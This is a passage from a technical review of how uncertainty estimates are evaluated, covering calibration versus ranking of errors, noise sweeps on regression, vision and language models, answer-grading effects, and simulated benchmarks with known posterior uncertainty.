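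The published figures suggest that the real dropout intervals have a fault of this general kind. If every error had been normal with a standard deviation of 4.27σ, the uncorrected 95% intervals would have contained only 35% of the true values. They contained 51%, so many errors were smaller than that relative to σ, and some must have been much larger. After correction, those same intervals extend about 0.46 standard deviations either way and should contain 35% of the true values, so the corrected scores pass at the 95% level but fail at the 35% level. Local differences in width would explain this, but so would errors with heavy tails everywhere, and the averages alone cannot separate the two.

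The clearest local failure is in the paper's separate data set on car crashes, where the network predicts how far parts of the car's body move. Tangsali and colleagues tested it on seven simulated crashes. At the points that matter most to the designers, the corrected Gaussian process had an error ratio of 0.99, and its 95% intervals contained 93.3% of the true values. But its errors were 3.54 times as large in two of the crashes as in the other five, while its standard deviations were the same in both groups.

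If we assume a constant standard deviation and normal errors, the errors would be about half the stated size in the five easy crashes and 1.7 times the stated size in the two hard ones. The intervals would then contain about 75% of the true values in the hard crashes and practically all of them in the easy ones. That makes 93% overall, which agrees with the published figure.

Grouping predictions by σ, as error-based calibration does, would not expose this fault, because the hard and easy crashes have similar σ and would fall in the same bins. The test has to group predictions by some property of the crash, as Pernot's test of adaptivity does. The two groupings are equivalent only if σ rises or falls steadily with that property.

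Correct widths at each point also don't guarantee a correct width for a quantity computed from all of them. Drag is a sum over the whole surface. Adding the variances at each point assumes that the errors are independent, but neighbouring points tend to be wrong in the same direction. Tangsali and colleagues also computed the drag for each ensemble member and took the standard deviation of the results, which differed from the summed-variance estimate by a factor of 15 to 22. For dropout, the two estimates differed by a factor of only about 1.1. Neither calculation produced drag uncertainties that consistently identified the cars with the largest drag errors.

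### Calibrated scores that cannot rank

A score can also be calibrated but unable to rank predictions, like the constant confidence of 0.8 in the first section. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares a model like this with one that ranks well but is miscalibrated. Both predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

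| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model B is badly calibrated, but an investor who ignores every prediction with a confidence of 0.4 never loses. Which model is better depends on the use. Model B's perfect ranking doesn't help if abstaining is impossible, as with a weather forecast that must go out every day.

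Regression has the same loophole. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) notes that a model that reports its average error as the uncertainty for every molecule is well calibrated but not very useful.

A score can even vary at random and still pass a calibration test. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, prove this for the test that compares predicted percentiles with observed frequencies. Suppose the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prediction, the model draws another number from the same distribution, drops its sign, and uses it as the width of a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on zero. The ratio of two independent draws from this normal distribution follows a Cauchy distribution, so exactly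 10% of the true values fall below their predicted 10th percentiles, 20% below their 20th, and so on.

The test does not detect this because it averages over predictions with different widths. Levi and colleagues' own check, error-based calibration, detects random widths. A constant σ still passes, so they also report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the predicted σ values divided by their mean), which is zero when σ is constant.

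Together, those two numbers give some information about ranking. If the root-mean-square error equals σ at every value of σ, and σ varies a lot, then predictions with higher scores have larger typical errors. Such a score will normally rank about as well as a correct score can. The usual measures of ranking and calibration are separate, but a useless score is less likely to pass a stricter calibration test.

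### How far the two agree across 523 classifiers

These examples show only that a model can have good ranking without good calibration, or the reverse. Galil and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 523 existing classifiers on clean ImageNet images. For each model, they used the top softmax probability as the confidence score and computed the failure AUROC and expected calibration error.

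The Spearman correlation between the two measures was −0.44. Lower calibration error is better, so the negative sign means that models which ranked better also tended to be better calibrated, though the agreement is loose. If the two measures were jointly normal, a correlation of this size would mean that the better-ranking model in a random pair is also the better calibrated one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

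Within families of similar models, ranking quality and calibration error could be strongly correlated in either direction. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiTs, a type of image transformer. The XCiTs that were best at ranking were therefore mostly the worst calibrated, and anyone choosing an XCiT for its low calibration error would probably have picked one that was worse at ranking.

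Training methods also differed in which property they improved:

- **Distillation**, in which a network learns from the outputs of another network, gave the largest improvements in both. The new network often did better than its teacher on both measures.
- **Temperature scaling** usually improved both, but harmed some models. Ranking tended to improve when the fitted temperature was below 1 and to get worse when it was above 1.
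- **Monte Carlo dropout**, with entropy as the score, consistently made ranking worse. Galil and colleagues did not measure its calibration, because entropy is not a probability.

The finding on temperature scaling conflicts with *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, which found that it improved calibration but not ordering. The number of classes may explain part of the conflict. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two images with the same top probability can differ greatly in how the remaining probability is divided, which makes it easier for a change in temperature to reorder them. Either way, better calibration is weak evidence of better ordering, and vice versa.

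Some vision transformers were the best on both measures, so an engineer does not always have to give up one for the other.

### Two recent studies that report both

*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (Tan and McBeth, 2026) predicts the blood glucose of 25 patients over the next 30 minutes. It compares dropout with evidential networks, like the one used for the ionization potentials, and with Bayesian ridge regression, a simple linear method. It defines calibration error as the average gap between the stated and actual share of true values inside an interval.

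| Method | Spearman correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, three networks | 0.63 to 0.68 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Dropout, three networks | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Ridge regression | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The evidential networks did best on both measures. Ridge regression ranked errors much better than dropout but had a larger calibration error. Its intervals were too wide and dropout's were too narrow, a difference the calibration error doesn't show. Tan and McBeth suggest warning a patient when the interval reaches a dangerously low glucose level, even if the prediction itself does not. Intervals that are too narrow would then miss events, and ones that are too wide would cause false alarms, however well the uncertainty scores ranked errors.

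In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati found that the same change in data moved ranking and calibration in opposite directions. They trained ensembles to predict molecular energies using only the lower-energy half of each molecule's configurations, then tested them on higher-energy ones. They first trained some of the ensembles on a larger set of less accurate energies.

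| | Spearman, familiar energies | Spearman, high energies | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate energies only | 0.315 | 0.556 | 0.44 | 1.64 |
| With pretraining | 0.457 | 0.640 | 0.43 | 2.97 |

The higher correlations do not prove that the scores improved. High-energy errors are larger and easier to rank, as Tolloso and colleagues point out, so the correlation for a correct score might have risen as much. The scores clearly lost calibration, though, and anyone who looked only at the correlations would have concluded that the uncertainty estimates had improved.

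Recalibrating with isotonic regression fitted on familiar energies cut the calibration error there by more than half, but at high energies it raised the error from 1.64 to 6.42 without pretraining and from 2.97 to 8.11 with it. The fitted function is flat beyond the largest variance in the validation data, so it could not output variances large enough for the high-energy predictions. The correlations fell by less than 0.01.

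### What a noise sweep has to add

Ranking can also be good while interval widths are wrong in a noise sweep. Correlations and risk-coverage curves at each noise level, such as those Pace and colleagues reported for body landmarks, don't measure calibration. That requires comparing stated and observed error at every noise level, for example with Pernot's check on the average of (error/σ)².

Suppose noise multiplies every true standard deviation by the same factor, while the predicted ones rise by a smaller factor:

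| Noise | Observed error | Stated error | Observed/stated | Inside the 95% interval | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.51 |
| Moderate | 13 | 11 | 1.18 | 90% | 0.51 |
| Strong | 20 | 12.5 | 1.60 | 78% | 0.51 |

Both error columns are root mean squares. A correct uncertainty score whose standard deviations are evenly spread over a tenfold range has a correlation of 0.51. The ranking is as good as it can be at every noise level, but under strong noise more than a fifth of the true values fall outside the intervals.

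Any multiplier should come from clean validation data and stay fixed for the whole sweep. Refitting it at each noise level would return the fifth column to 95% in every row and hide the fault. A deployed system also wouldn't have the correct answers needed to refit it. Pooling the noise levels can hide the fault too, because intervals that are too wide on clean inputs can offset ones that are too narrow on noisy inputs, as in the crashes.

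Tangsali and colleagues did not add noise, but they kept their multipliers fixed when they changed the body style. On estate cars, the corrected error ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.13 for dropout and from 1.00 to 1.34 for the Gaussian process, while both methods' correlations with error barely changed. The ensemble's ratio rose only to 1.06. The Gaussian process had the best widths before correction, but its corrected ratio rose the most.

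They also divided the growth in the standard deviation σ by the growth in error. On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error was 35% larger than on fastbacks and its σ only 11% larger, so the ratio was 1.11/1.35 = 0.82. Multiplying every σ by the same constant cannot change this ratio, because it scales σ equally for estates and fastbacks. The ratio was below 1 for every method on both new body styles.

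A larger change hurt calibration much more. On wing sections tilted at angles outside the training range, the corrected error ratio was 4.66 for the Gaussian process and 2.05 for dropout, although the correlations with error were still 0.68 and 0.63. Dropout's smaller ratio doesn't make it the better method, because its average relative error was already 0.181 at angles within that range and rose only to 0.191, while the Gaussian process's rose from 0.085 to 0.150. A noise sweep should therefore report the error as well as the ratio, since a model that is poor on clean inputs has less accuracy to lose and can look better calibrated under noise.

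## Text and language models, where words cannot take Gaussian noise directly

Car surfaces, images and joint positions are lists of numbers, so a tester can add Gaussian noise to them directly. Text consists of discrete symbols. Software splits it into tokens and gives each an ID number, but these numbers are arbitrary labels. Adding 0.3 to token number 4,512 gives a number that matches no token, and adding enough to reach another whole number gives an unrelated token.

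Testers therefore add the noise further inside the model or change the text in some other way:

| Substitute | What it tests | Usual measure of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in embeddings or hidden states | Small shifts in the model's internal representation of the words | Standard deviation of the noise |
| Typos | Badly typed text | Number or share of characters changed |
| Paraphrases | New wording with the same meaning | None |
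| Change of domain or language | Real text unlike the training data | None |

An embedding is the list of numbers, often thousands of them, that a language model looks up for each token before any other computation. Hidden states are the lists that later layers compute from the embeddings.

Gaussian noise added to embeddings has no common scale across models. If embeddings have 4,096 numbers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each one moves a token by a distance of about 0.64, which could be negligible or overwhelming depending on how far apart the model's embeddings lie. The noisy embedding also matches no real word, so no user could have typed it.

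Typo rates are just as hard to compare. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) changes one or two characters per question, which is a much larger share of a short trivia question than of a long maths problem. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) uses severities from 0.05 to 0.30 for both swapped letters and deleted words, which do different kinds of damage. The effect of a typo also depends on where it falls. Writing "becuase" for "because" is harmless, but changing "not" to "now" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

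One way to compare typos with embedding noise is to match them by loss of accuracy. A tester could find the typo rate and the noise level that each lower accuracy by 10 points, then compare the uncertainty scores at those two settings.

Unlike Gaussian noise on a joint position, a typo can also change the correct answer. If a typo turns 15 apples into 51, a model that solves the problem for 51 is right about the text it received, but the test marks it wrong.

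### Embedding noise as a source of scores

Most recent work with embedding noise uses it to compute an uncertainty score, not to test one. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to locate where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. They repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and the finished response, each time recomputing the probability of every token in the response. A token's score is the variance of its log-probability across these runs.

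In one example, a model tracking football players who swap positions wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder. Noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696, but barely changed that of "At", a harmless word that opened a later sentence (0.252 to 0.248). The probability of "At" was low because "After" or "Now" would have worked as well, so checking for low probability alone would have flagged "At" instead of "left".

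Wen and colleagues tested the method on 300 responses that contained a mistake. With 10% of a response flagged, the noise score located the first wrong step in 40% of a Llama model's maths answers, and token entropy did so in 20%. A small change chosen to make the response less probable did slightly better than noise, at 45%, but the margin of error is about 6 points.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) compares two ways of probing a model: adding noise to its embeddings and paraphrasing. The noise-based score did better on trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.763 against 0.699, perhaps because paraphrases also change the meaning by uncontrolled amounts. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to hidden states while the model generates several answers, and uses the disagreement among the answers as the uncertainty score.

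These results are evidence that sensitivity to noise is related to error, but they don't show how a score based on that sensitivity behaves as its inputs get worse. Testing such a score by adding more embedding noise would be partly circular.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) does use graded noise. It estimates confidence from a language model's internal activations and blends these with random Gaussian values in increasing proportions. The estimates deteriorated until they were no better than always stating the average accuracy. But the blending affected both the estimator's training and test data, and it did not change the language model's answers. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain useful information, but it does not show that the estimator is robust.

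### Typos that lower accuracy but not confidence

Yadav and colleagues ran a more direct test on LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a hidden answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They gave it the same 400 school maths problems with and without swapped letters:

| | Clean text | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.560 | 0.373 |
| Average confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
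| Expected calibration error | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

Accuracy fell by 19 points, while confidence fell by less than one point. Confidence also seems to have become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, though with 400 problems per condition, AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.06. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error under noise from 0.610 to 0.133 but left the AUROC at 0.575.

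A simple detector using the model's hidden states could tell problems with typos from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Used as a confidence score, the same detector was the best calibrated in the comparison but barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. It resembles the hypothetical noise detector in the section on body landmarks, whose scores rose with noise but were unrelated to error among inputs with the same noise level.

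Yadav and colleagues instead trained a readout on the answer's hidden states, which raised the AUROC to 0.665. Generating more answers and checking whether they agreed gave higher AUROCs, 0.711 with one extra answer and 0.842 with ten, but each extra answer requires another full run of the model.

Confidence may stay high because the model silently repairs a damaged question into a coherent one and solves that instead. Its confidence would then reflect how well the answer fits the repaired question, which may not be the one the user asked.

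### Sentence difficulty across languages and domains

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested uncertainty scores on real text that differs from the training data. Their title mentions noise, but they added none to the text and left the relation between noise and uncertainty largely to later work. Their classifier, based on multilingual BERT, labels sentences as simple or complex. They trained it on Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian text, and also applied it to encyclopedia articles in five languages and to Spanish news. The training data did not include Catalan, Italian or Spanish.

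They describe their comparison as covering nine uncertainty methods, but list ten:

- **From the class probabilities:** the top softmax probability and entropy, each with and without Monte Carlo dropout, and two measures of disagreement between dropout passes.
- **From the network's internal features:** Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a sentence lies from the training examples of each class, and two general outlier detectors, local outlier factor and isolation forest.
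- **Hybrid:** a mix of the ranks from Mahalanobis distance and class probability.

With two classes, entropy and the top probability always rank predictions in the same order. The same holds for their dropout versions, so the ten methods produce only eight different rankings.

On familiar text, softmax confidence compared well with the dropout version. Its failure AUROC was 0.64 to 0.70 in Arabic, English, French and Russian, while the dropout version's was 0.62 to 0.65 and took 13 times as long to compute.

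In the headline result, withholding the 10% least certain predictions raised macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro F1 is its average over the classes. The detailed results suggest a slightly smaller gain, with a starting score of 0.83 and an average gain of about 3.1 points from softmax confidence. The appendix also lists an average gain of 3.4 points, but this matches the result of picking the best method separately for each language, which requires seeing the answers first.

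About 41% of the predictions withheld for low softmax confidence were wrong, compared with about 15% of all predictions. Withholding 100 of 1,000 predictions therefore removes about 41 of the 150 errors, whereas an oracle would remove 100. When 1% of predictions were withheld, 58% of those withheld were wrong. In the appendix, this figure is described as the share of all errors captured, which is impossible at an error rate of about 15%.

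Dropout did better when the text changed. The table gives the change in macro F1, in points, after withholding the least certain predictions:

| Test set | Softmax, 5% withheld | Dropout, 5% withheld | Softmax, 15% withheld | Dropout, 15% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedia | −0.90 | 0.61 | −0.13 | 2.61 |
| English encyclopedia | 0.23 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 4.64 |
| French encyclopedia | 0.25 | 0.92 | 2.15 | 2.85 |
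| Spanish encyclopedia | 0.89 | 0.99 | 2.64 | 2.98 |
| Spanish news | −1.79 | 0.72 | −0.16 | 2.78 |

In Catalan, withholding 5% of predictions based on softmax confidence made the results worse, because 32% of the withheld predictions were wrong, compared with 37% of all predictions. The Spanish news figures are much less reliable, because 5% of that test set is only 17 sentences.

In the abstract, Khallaf and Sharoff go further, describing dropout methods as consistently strong across all languages, with more robust calibration. In the results section, however, they call Mahalanobis distance the most reliable and consistent choice overall, and find softmax confidence strong on nearly all measures. They also note that the calibration of the dropout disagreement scores varied more between training runs. Dropout's advantage comes mainly from the withholding tests on unfamiliar text, where Mahalanobis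 distance was unstable.

### Nine measures that disagree

Khallaf and Sharoff also compared nine measures of the scores' quality using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how often two measures put a pair of results in the same order. Failure AUROC and the normalized area under the risk-coverage curve had correlations of 0.57 to 0.80, meaning they ordered 79% to 90% of pairs the same way. Failure AUROC and calibration error did so for only 50% to 59% of pairs, which is close to chance.

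Some of this disagreement comes from how the measures were applied. Most of the scores are not probabilities, so Khallaf and Sharoff rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1 before measuring calibration. The hybrid score is an average of ranks, so its average confidence is always 0.5. The English classifier was right about 89% of the time, and the difference of 0.39 equals the published calibration error. This error doesn't measure how useful the hybrid score is, since a fitted conversion to probabilities could remove the gap.

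More seriously, the published areas under the risk-coverage curve range from 0.72 to 0.95, although at these error rates even the worst possible ordering would give only about 0.5. Most of the values look like average accuracy instead of average error, so higher should be better. Khallaf and Sharoff treat lower as better, so they rank isolation forest first. Isolation forest's area for French is 0.76, below the 0.88 that a random order would give, yet its failure AUROC is a good 0.78. Its scores were probably reversed when the area was calculated.

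### Noisy images and written answers

Models that answer questions about images can take Gaussian noise in the image, so they allow an ordinary noise sweep even though their output is text. The best recent experiments also check whether a threshold survives the change. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) sets a threshold on token probability so that each model answers 90% of clean images, then keeps it fixed:

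| Model | Images | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Wrong answers, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| | Severe low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| | Severe glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7 billion parameters | Clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| | Severe low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| | Severe glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

Both models answered less often on damaged images, but only the larger one withheld all its wrong answers. This is better than Ferdous's result for Qwen2-VL-2B, whose confidence hardly changed in severe low light. Ferdous saw the same failure in a second small model, SmolVLM, whose accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42. Its failure AUROC there was 0.54, barely above chance.

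Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, used true Gaussian noise at five severities. For easy questions, a straight line through the calibration errors explained 88% of their variation for Claude 3 Opus and 93% for Gemini Pro Vision, but only 53% for GPT-4 Vision. Each severity had only 36 easy questions because the researchers graded all of the more than 3,700 answers by hand.

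The reported accuracy and calibration both exclude refusals. If a model refuses 12 of 36 questions and gets 18 of the other 24 right, its accuracy is 75%, although it answered only half of the questions correctly. As noise increases and refusals become more common, the results cover a smaller and probably easier set of questions. Reporting the share of questions answered at each noise severity would show how much the set shrinks.

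Scores based on several sampled answers change between runs even when the input doesn't, so *VLM-UQBench* compares the effect of each change to the input with the difference between two sets of answers to the same clean input. The effect of changing the image exceeded that difference in 112 of 168 settings, but the effect of changing the text did so in only 61 or 62 of 120. A change with no effect would exceed it about half the time, so this is weak evidence that the scores responded to altered text.

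It is also hard to compare how strongly different scores respond to noise. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), image noise raised four scores by between 1% and 498%. The score that rose by 1% averages about −7.5, so it has no natural zero, and adding a constant would change the percentage.

### When the error itself is uncertain

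A joint position has a measurable error, but someone has to decide whether a written answer is wrong. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, separate this decision from the measure applied afterwards. They sort the measures used for language models into seven families:

| Family | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Whether wrong answers have higher uncertainty | AUROC, AURC |
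| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies | Expected calibration error |
| Scoring | Calibration combined with how concentrated the predictions are | Brier score |
| Decision | Results at one chosen threshold | Accuracy, F1 |
| Regression | Correlation with a continuous grade | Spearman correlation |
| Coverage | Whether a set of answers includes an acceptable one as often as promised | Coverage probability |
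| Faithfulness | Agreement between two uncertainty signals from one model | Rank correlation |

Of 159 surveyed papers, 146 test whether uncertainty predicts correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking metrics. Spearman correlation belongs with the regression metrics because it is most informative when answers are scored on a scale, such as the share of claims in a biography that a knowledge source supports. Most tests, however, mark answers only as right or wrong.

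The marking rule can change the result more than the choice of measure does. Exact matching rejects "$0.10" when the reference answer is "10 cents". ROUGE-L scores how much wording an answer shares with the reference, in the same order, and the tester chooses the passing score. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, about 60% of one set of summaries were correct with a passing score of 0.2, 22% with 0.3 and 6% with 0.4. Even if the failure AUROC were 0.7 at all three passing scores, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error would fall from 0.34 to 0.29 and then 0.16. A model with an average confidence of 60% would match its overall accuracy at a passing score of 0.2 but be overconfident by 54 percentage points at 0.4.

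Grading answers by meaning, whether people or another language model do it, avoids many of these false rejections but introduces other errors. For example, if 30% of answers are wrong, the true failure AUROC is 0.85, and the grader mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones at random, the measured AUROC is 0.76.

Grading mistakes may also become more common with noise. A model given a garbled question might put the correct answer in a longer sentence, which exact matching would mark wrong. The uncertainty score would then seem to track errors less well, even though only the grading had become worse. Testers can check for this by having people grade a sample of answers at every noise level.

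### Withholding whole episodes

For a language model that acts, the natural unit to rank by uncertainty is an entire attempt at a task. In *GroundControl*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that steer a simulated robot to an object described in words. They ranked 300 navigation episodes per model by uncertainty and drew risk-coverage curves from the rankings, but added no noise.

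The score combines signs of trouble such as reversing direction, taking detours and making little progress towards the goal. Part of it comes from a Kalman filter, which predicts the next distance to the goal from the recent trend and reacts when the robot departs from that trend. For GPT-4o, the excess AURC was 0.0024, compared with 0.19 for the entropy of the robot's actions and 0.28 for a random score. The plain AURC on long tasks was high, at 0.55, because only 17% of those episodes succeeded, and even the oracle's was about 0.54.

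This near-perfect ranking is much less impressive than it looks, because the score includes most of the information needed to tell whether an episode succeeded. An episode succeeds if the robot ends within 1 metre of the target, and a quarter of the score's weight is on the final distance to the target divided by the starting distance. For a robot that starts 5 metres away, this ratio is at most 0.2 after a success and 1 if the robot gets no closer. Darabi and colleagues present the score as a way to anticipate failures, but they computed it from completed episodes. Computing it halfway through each episode, without using the true distance to the target, would be a fairer test.

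A noise sweep on such an agent would need a different design from one on fixed inputs. Noise in one camera image can change the robot's next move, after which its camera captures different images than in the clean run. The tester can then compare only the outcomes of the two runs, not their individual steps. Each set of tasks had 60 episodes, so a success rate near 58% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, and a moderate effect of noise would be hard to detect.

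## Simulated data where the true uncertainty is known

Even without grading mistakes, an observed error is a poor measure of the uncertainty a model should report, because it is a single random draw. This makes methods harder to tell apart. If the true standard deviations are spread evenly over a tenfold range, a score that has a correlation of 0.8 with them would have a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the observed errors, compared with 0.51 for a correct score. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.1.

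Real data do not come with true standard deviations. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore generated data whose true uncertainty they could calculate, and used that data to compare 17 methods.

### Posterior risk

A finite training set is compatible with many functions, some more probable than others. Wizgall and colleagues call the probability distribution over these functions the reference posterior. Posterior risk is the expected loss of the model's prediction if the true function comes from that distribution. For squared error it is

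posterior risk = noise variance + posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)²

The noise variance is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the true function were known. The other two terms are the epistemic part. The posterior variance measures how much the plausible functions differ at this input, and the last term measures how far the model's prediction is from the average of those functions.

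Suppose the plausible functions have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 at some input, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model predicts 2.4. The posterior risk is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.50. The last two terms are epistemic and make up half of the total.

Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty leave part of this out. The posterior variance alone, 0.09, ignores the model's poor fit. The squared distance from the one true function would be zero if the true value happened to be 2.4, even though the training data contained no evidence that the model's prediction was right.

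### Building the data

Wizgall and colleagues took the input columns of 13 real tables, on subjects such as wine and concrete, and replaced the targets. They built each task as follows:

1. Draw a function from a prior, which is a known probability distribution over functions.
2. Evaluate the function at the training inputs and add Gaussian noise of known variance.
3. Update the same prior with these training data to get the reference posterior.
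4. Draw 1,000 functions from the reference posterior and calculate their mean and variance at every test input.

The posterior is correct by construction, because step 3 starts from the prior that generated the data. Wizgall and colleagues used three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, in which nearby inputs have correlated outputs; sums of 200 decision trees, which produce sudden jumps; and small neural networks. The Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula. The other two require random sampling, which can be inaccurate if it stops too early. As a check, they counted how often the 90% posterior intervals contained the true function, and found that they did about 90% of the time for all three priors.

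The noise was in the targets, not the inputs. Depending on the condition, its level was constant, rose steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole range or left out the fifth of the data furthest from the centre, so that the model had to extrapolate there. Together these choices give 312 conditions, and Wizgall and colleagues ran each one ten times.

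### Which methods came closest

The Spearman correlations between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part. The two methods that came closest on both were VLGP, a Gaussian process that also models how the noise varies, and SNGP-Het, a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. An evidential network was among the two worst, although evidential networks ranked errors well in the glucose study. These results are compatible because a score can rank errors well even if the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is wrong.

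Every method's epistemic estimate agreed better with the posterior variance than with the full epistemic part, so the estimates tended to leave out error from the method's own poor fit. All the estimates agreed only weakly with the squared distance from the one true function, so a single outcome is a poor reference even when it contains no noise.

The ranking of methods depended little on the prior. Tree-based methods placed about four ranks higher when the data also came from trees, but the best and worst methods stayed the same.

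The comparison puts ensembles at a disadvantage. Wizgall and colleagues estimate that computing a variance from ten networks limits the correlation to about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for 128 dropout passes. A lower rank for the ensemble may therefore partly reflect having only ten networks. The benchmark also compares only ranks, so it doesn't test calibration.

### Separating the two kinds

If a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates always rise and fall together, reporting both adds little. But some correlation is correct, because noisy data reveal less about the function, so both kinds of uncertainty tend to be high in the same places. Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the true correlation:

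excess entanglement = ρ(estimated epistemic, estimated aleatoric) − ρ(true epistemic, true aleatoric)

The result depends on which definition of true epistemic uncertainty is used:

| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Excess, full epistemic part | Excess, posterior variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
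| Dropout | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Evidential trees | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The true correlation between noise variance and posterior variance averaged 0.42, so most methods were not far off by that definition. Evidential methods did worst because their epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate divided by another output. If that output hardly changes the order, the two estimates rank the inputs identically, as they did for the evidential trees. Low entanglement alone does not make a method good, though. The deep ensemble had less entanglement than VLGP, but VLGP's estimates were closer to the truth.

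An earlier benchmark had found much stronger correlations. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (NeurIPS 2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested 12 methods that split a classifier's uncertainty into two parts. On ImageNet, the two parts had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 for every method. The researchers compared disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates, and from this estimated that the data could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. That limit may be too low, since both quantities are noisy and noise weakens correlations, but the measured correlations are still well above it.

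They did find that one pair of scores, an ordinary network's uncertainty and a Mahalanobis distance from the training data, had a correlation of only 0.15. The distance score was also the best at detecting corrupted images. However, they had fitted it to corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the severity was one level higher.

The two benchmarks are hard to compare directly. Much of the difference may be because a regression network has separate outputs for the mean and the variance, whereas these classifiers derive both estimates from the same class probabilities.

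### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it is higher for unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues compared this test with their own benchmark by training the methods on white wines and using the epistemic scores to pick out red ones. As a group, red wines have very different chemical measurements from white wines. The test's ranking of the methods agreed well with the benchmark's, with a Kendall's W of 0.89. For two rankings, W is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the Spearman correlation, so ρ is 0.78.

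They then selected about 134 each of red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. Agreement fell to a W of 0.64, equivalent to a Spearman correlation of 0.28. Agreement with posterior variance alone had a W of 0.49, which means no association.

| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distances | Median for red wines divided by white, equal distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 | 1.05 |
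| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 | 0.85 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 | 1.49 |
| True posterior variance | 0.986 | 0.643 | 1.36 |

The AUROC here compares red wines with white ones. The last row covers only the tasks with a Gaussian process prior, where the posterior is exact.

The ensemble's uncertainty scores changed on red wine about as much as they should have, while those of the two best methods in the benchmark hardly changed. But once the effect of distance was removed, VLGP followed the true posterior variance much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. The true posterior variance separated the two colours with an AUROC of only 0.643, while a classifier trained to separate them reached 0.954. A high detection score therefore does not mean that the epistemic uncertainty is correct. This is a single example with few matched wines, but Paplhám, Waegeman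 and colleagues also found in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) that different tests rank methods differently. In their work, the true epistemic uncertainty was worse than standard scores at choosing which examples to label next.

### What input noise should raise

A linear example shows how input noise affects a model's prediction error. Suppose that y = wx exactly, and that a model has learned w from plenty of clean data. At test time, x arrives with added noise e, which has a standard deviation of s. The model predicts w(x + e), so the noise adds an error of w·e, with a standard deviation of |w|s. For w = 3 and s = 0.1, this standard deviation is 0.3.

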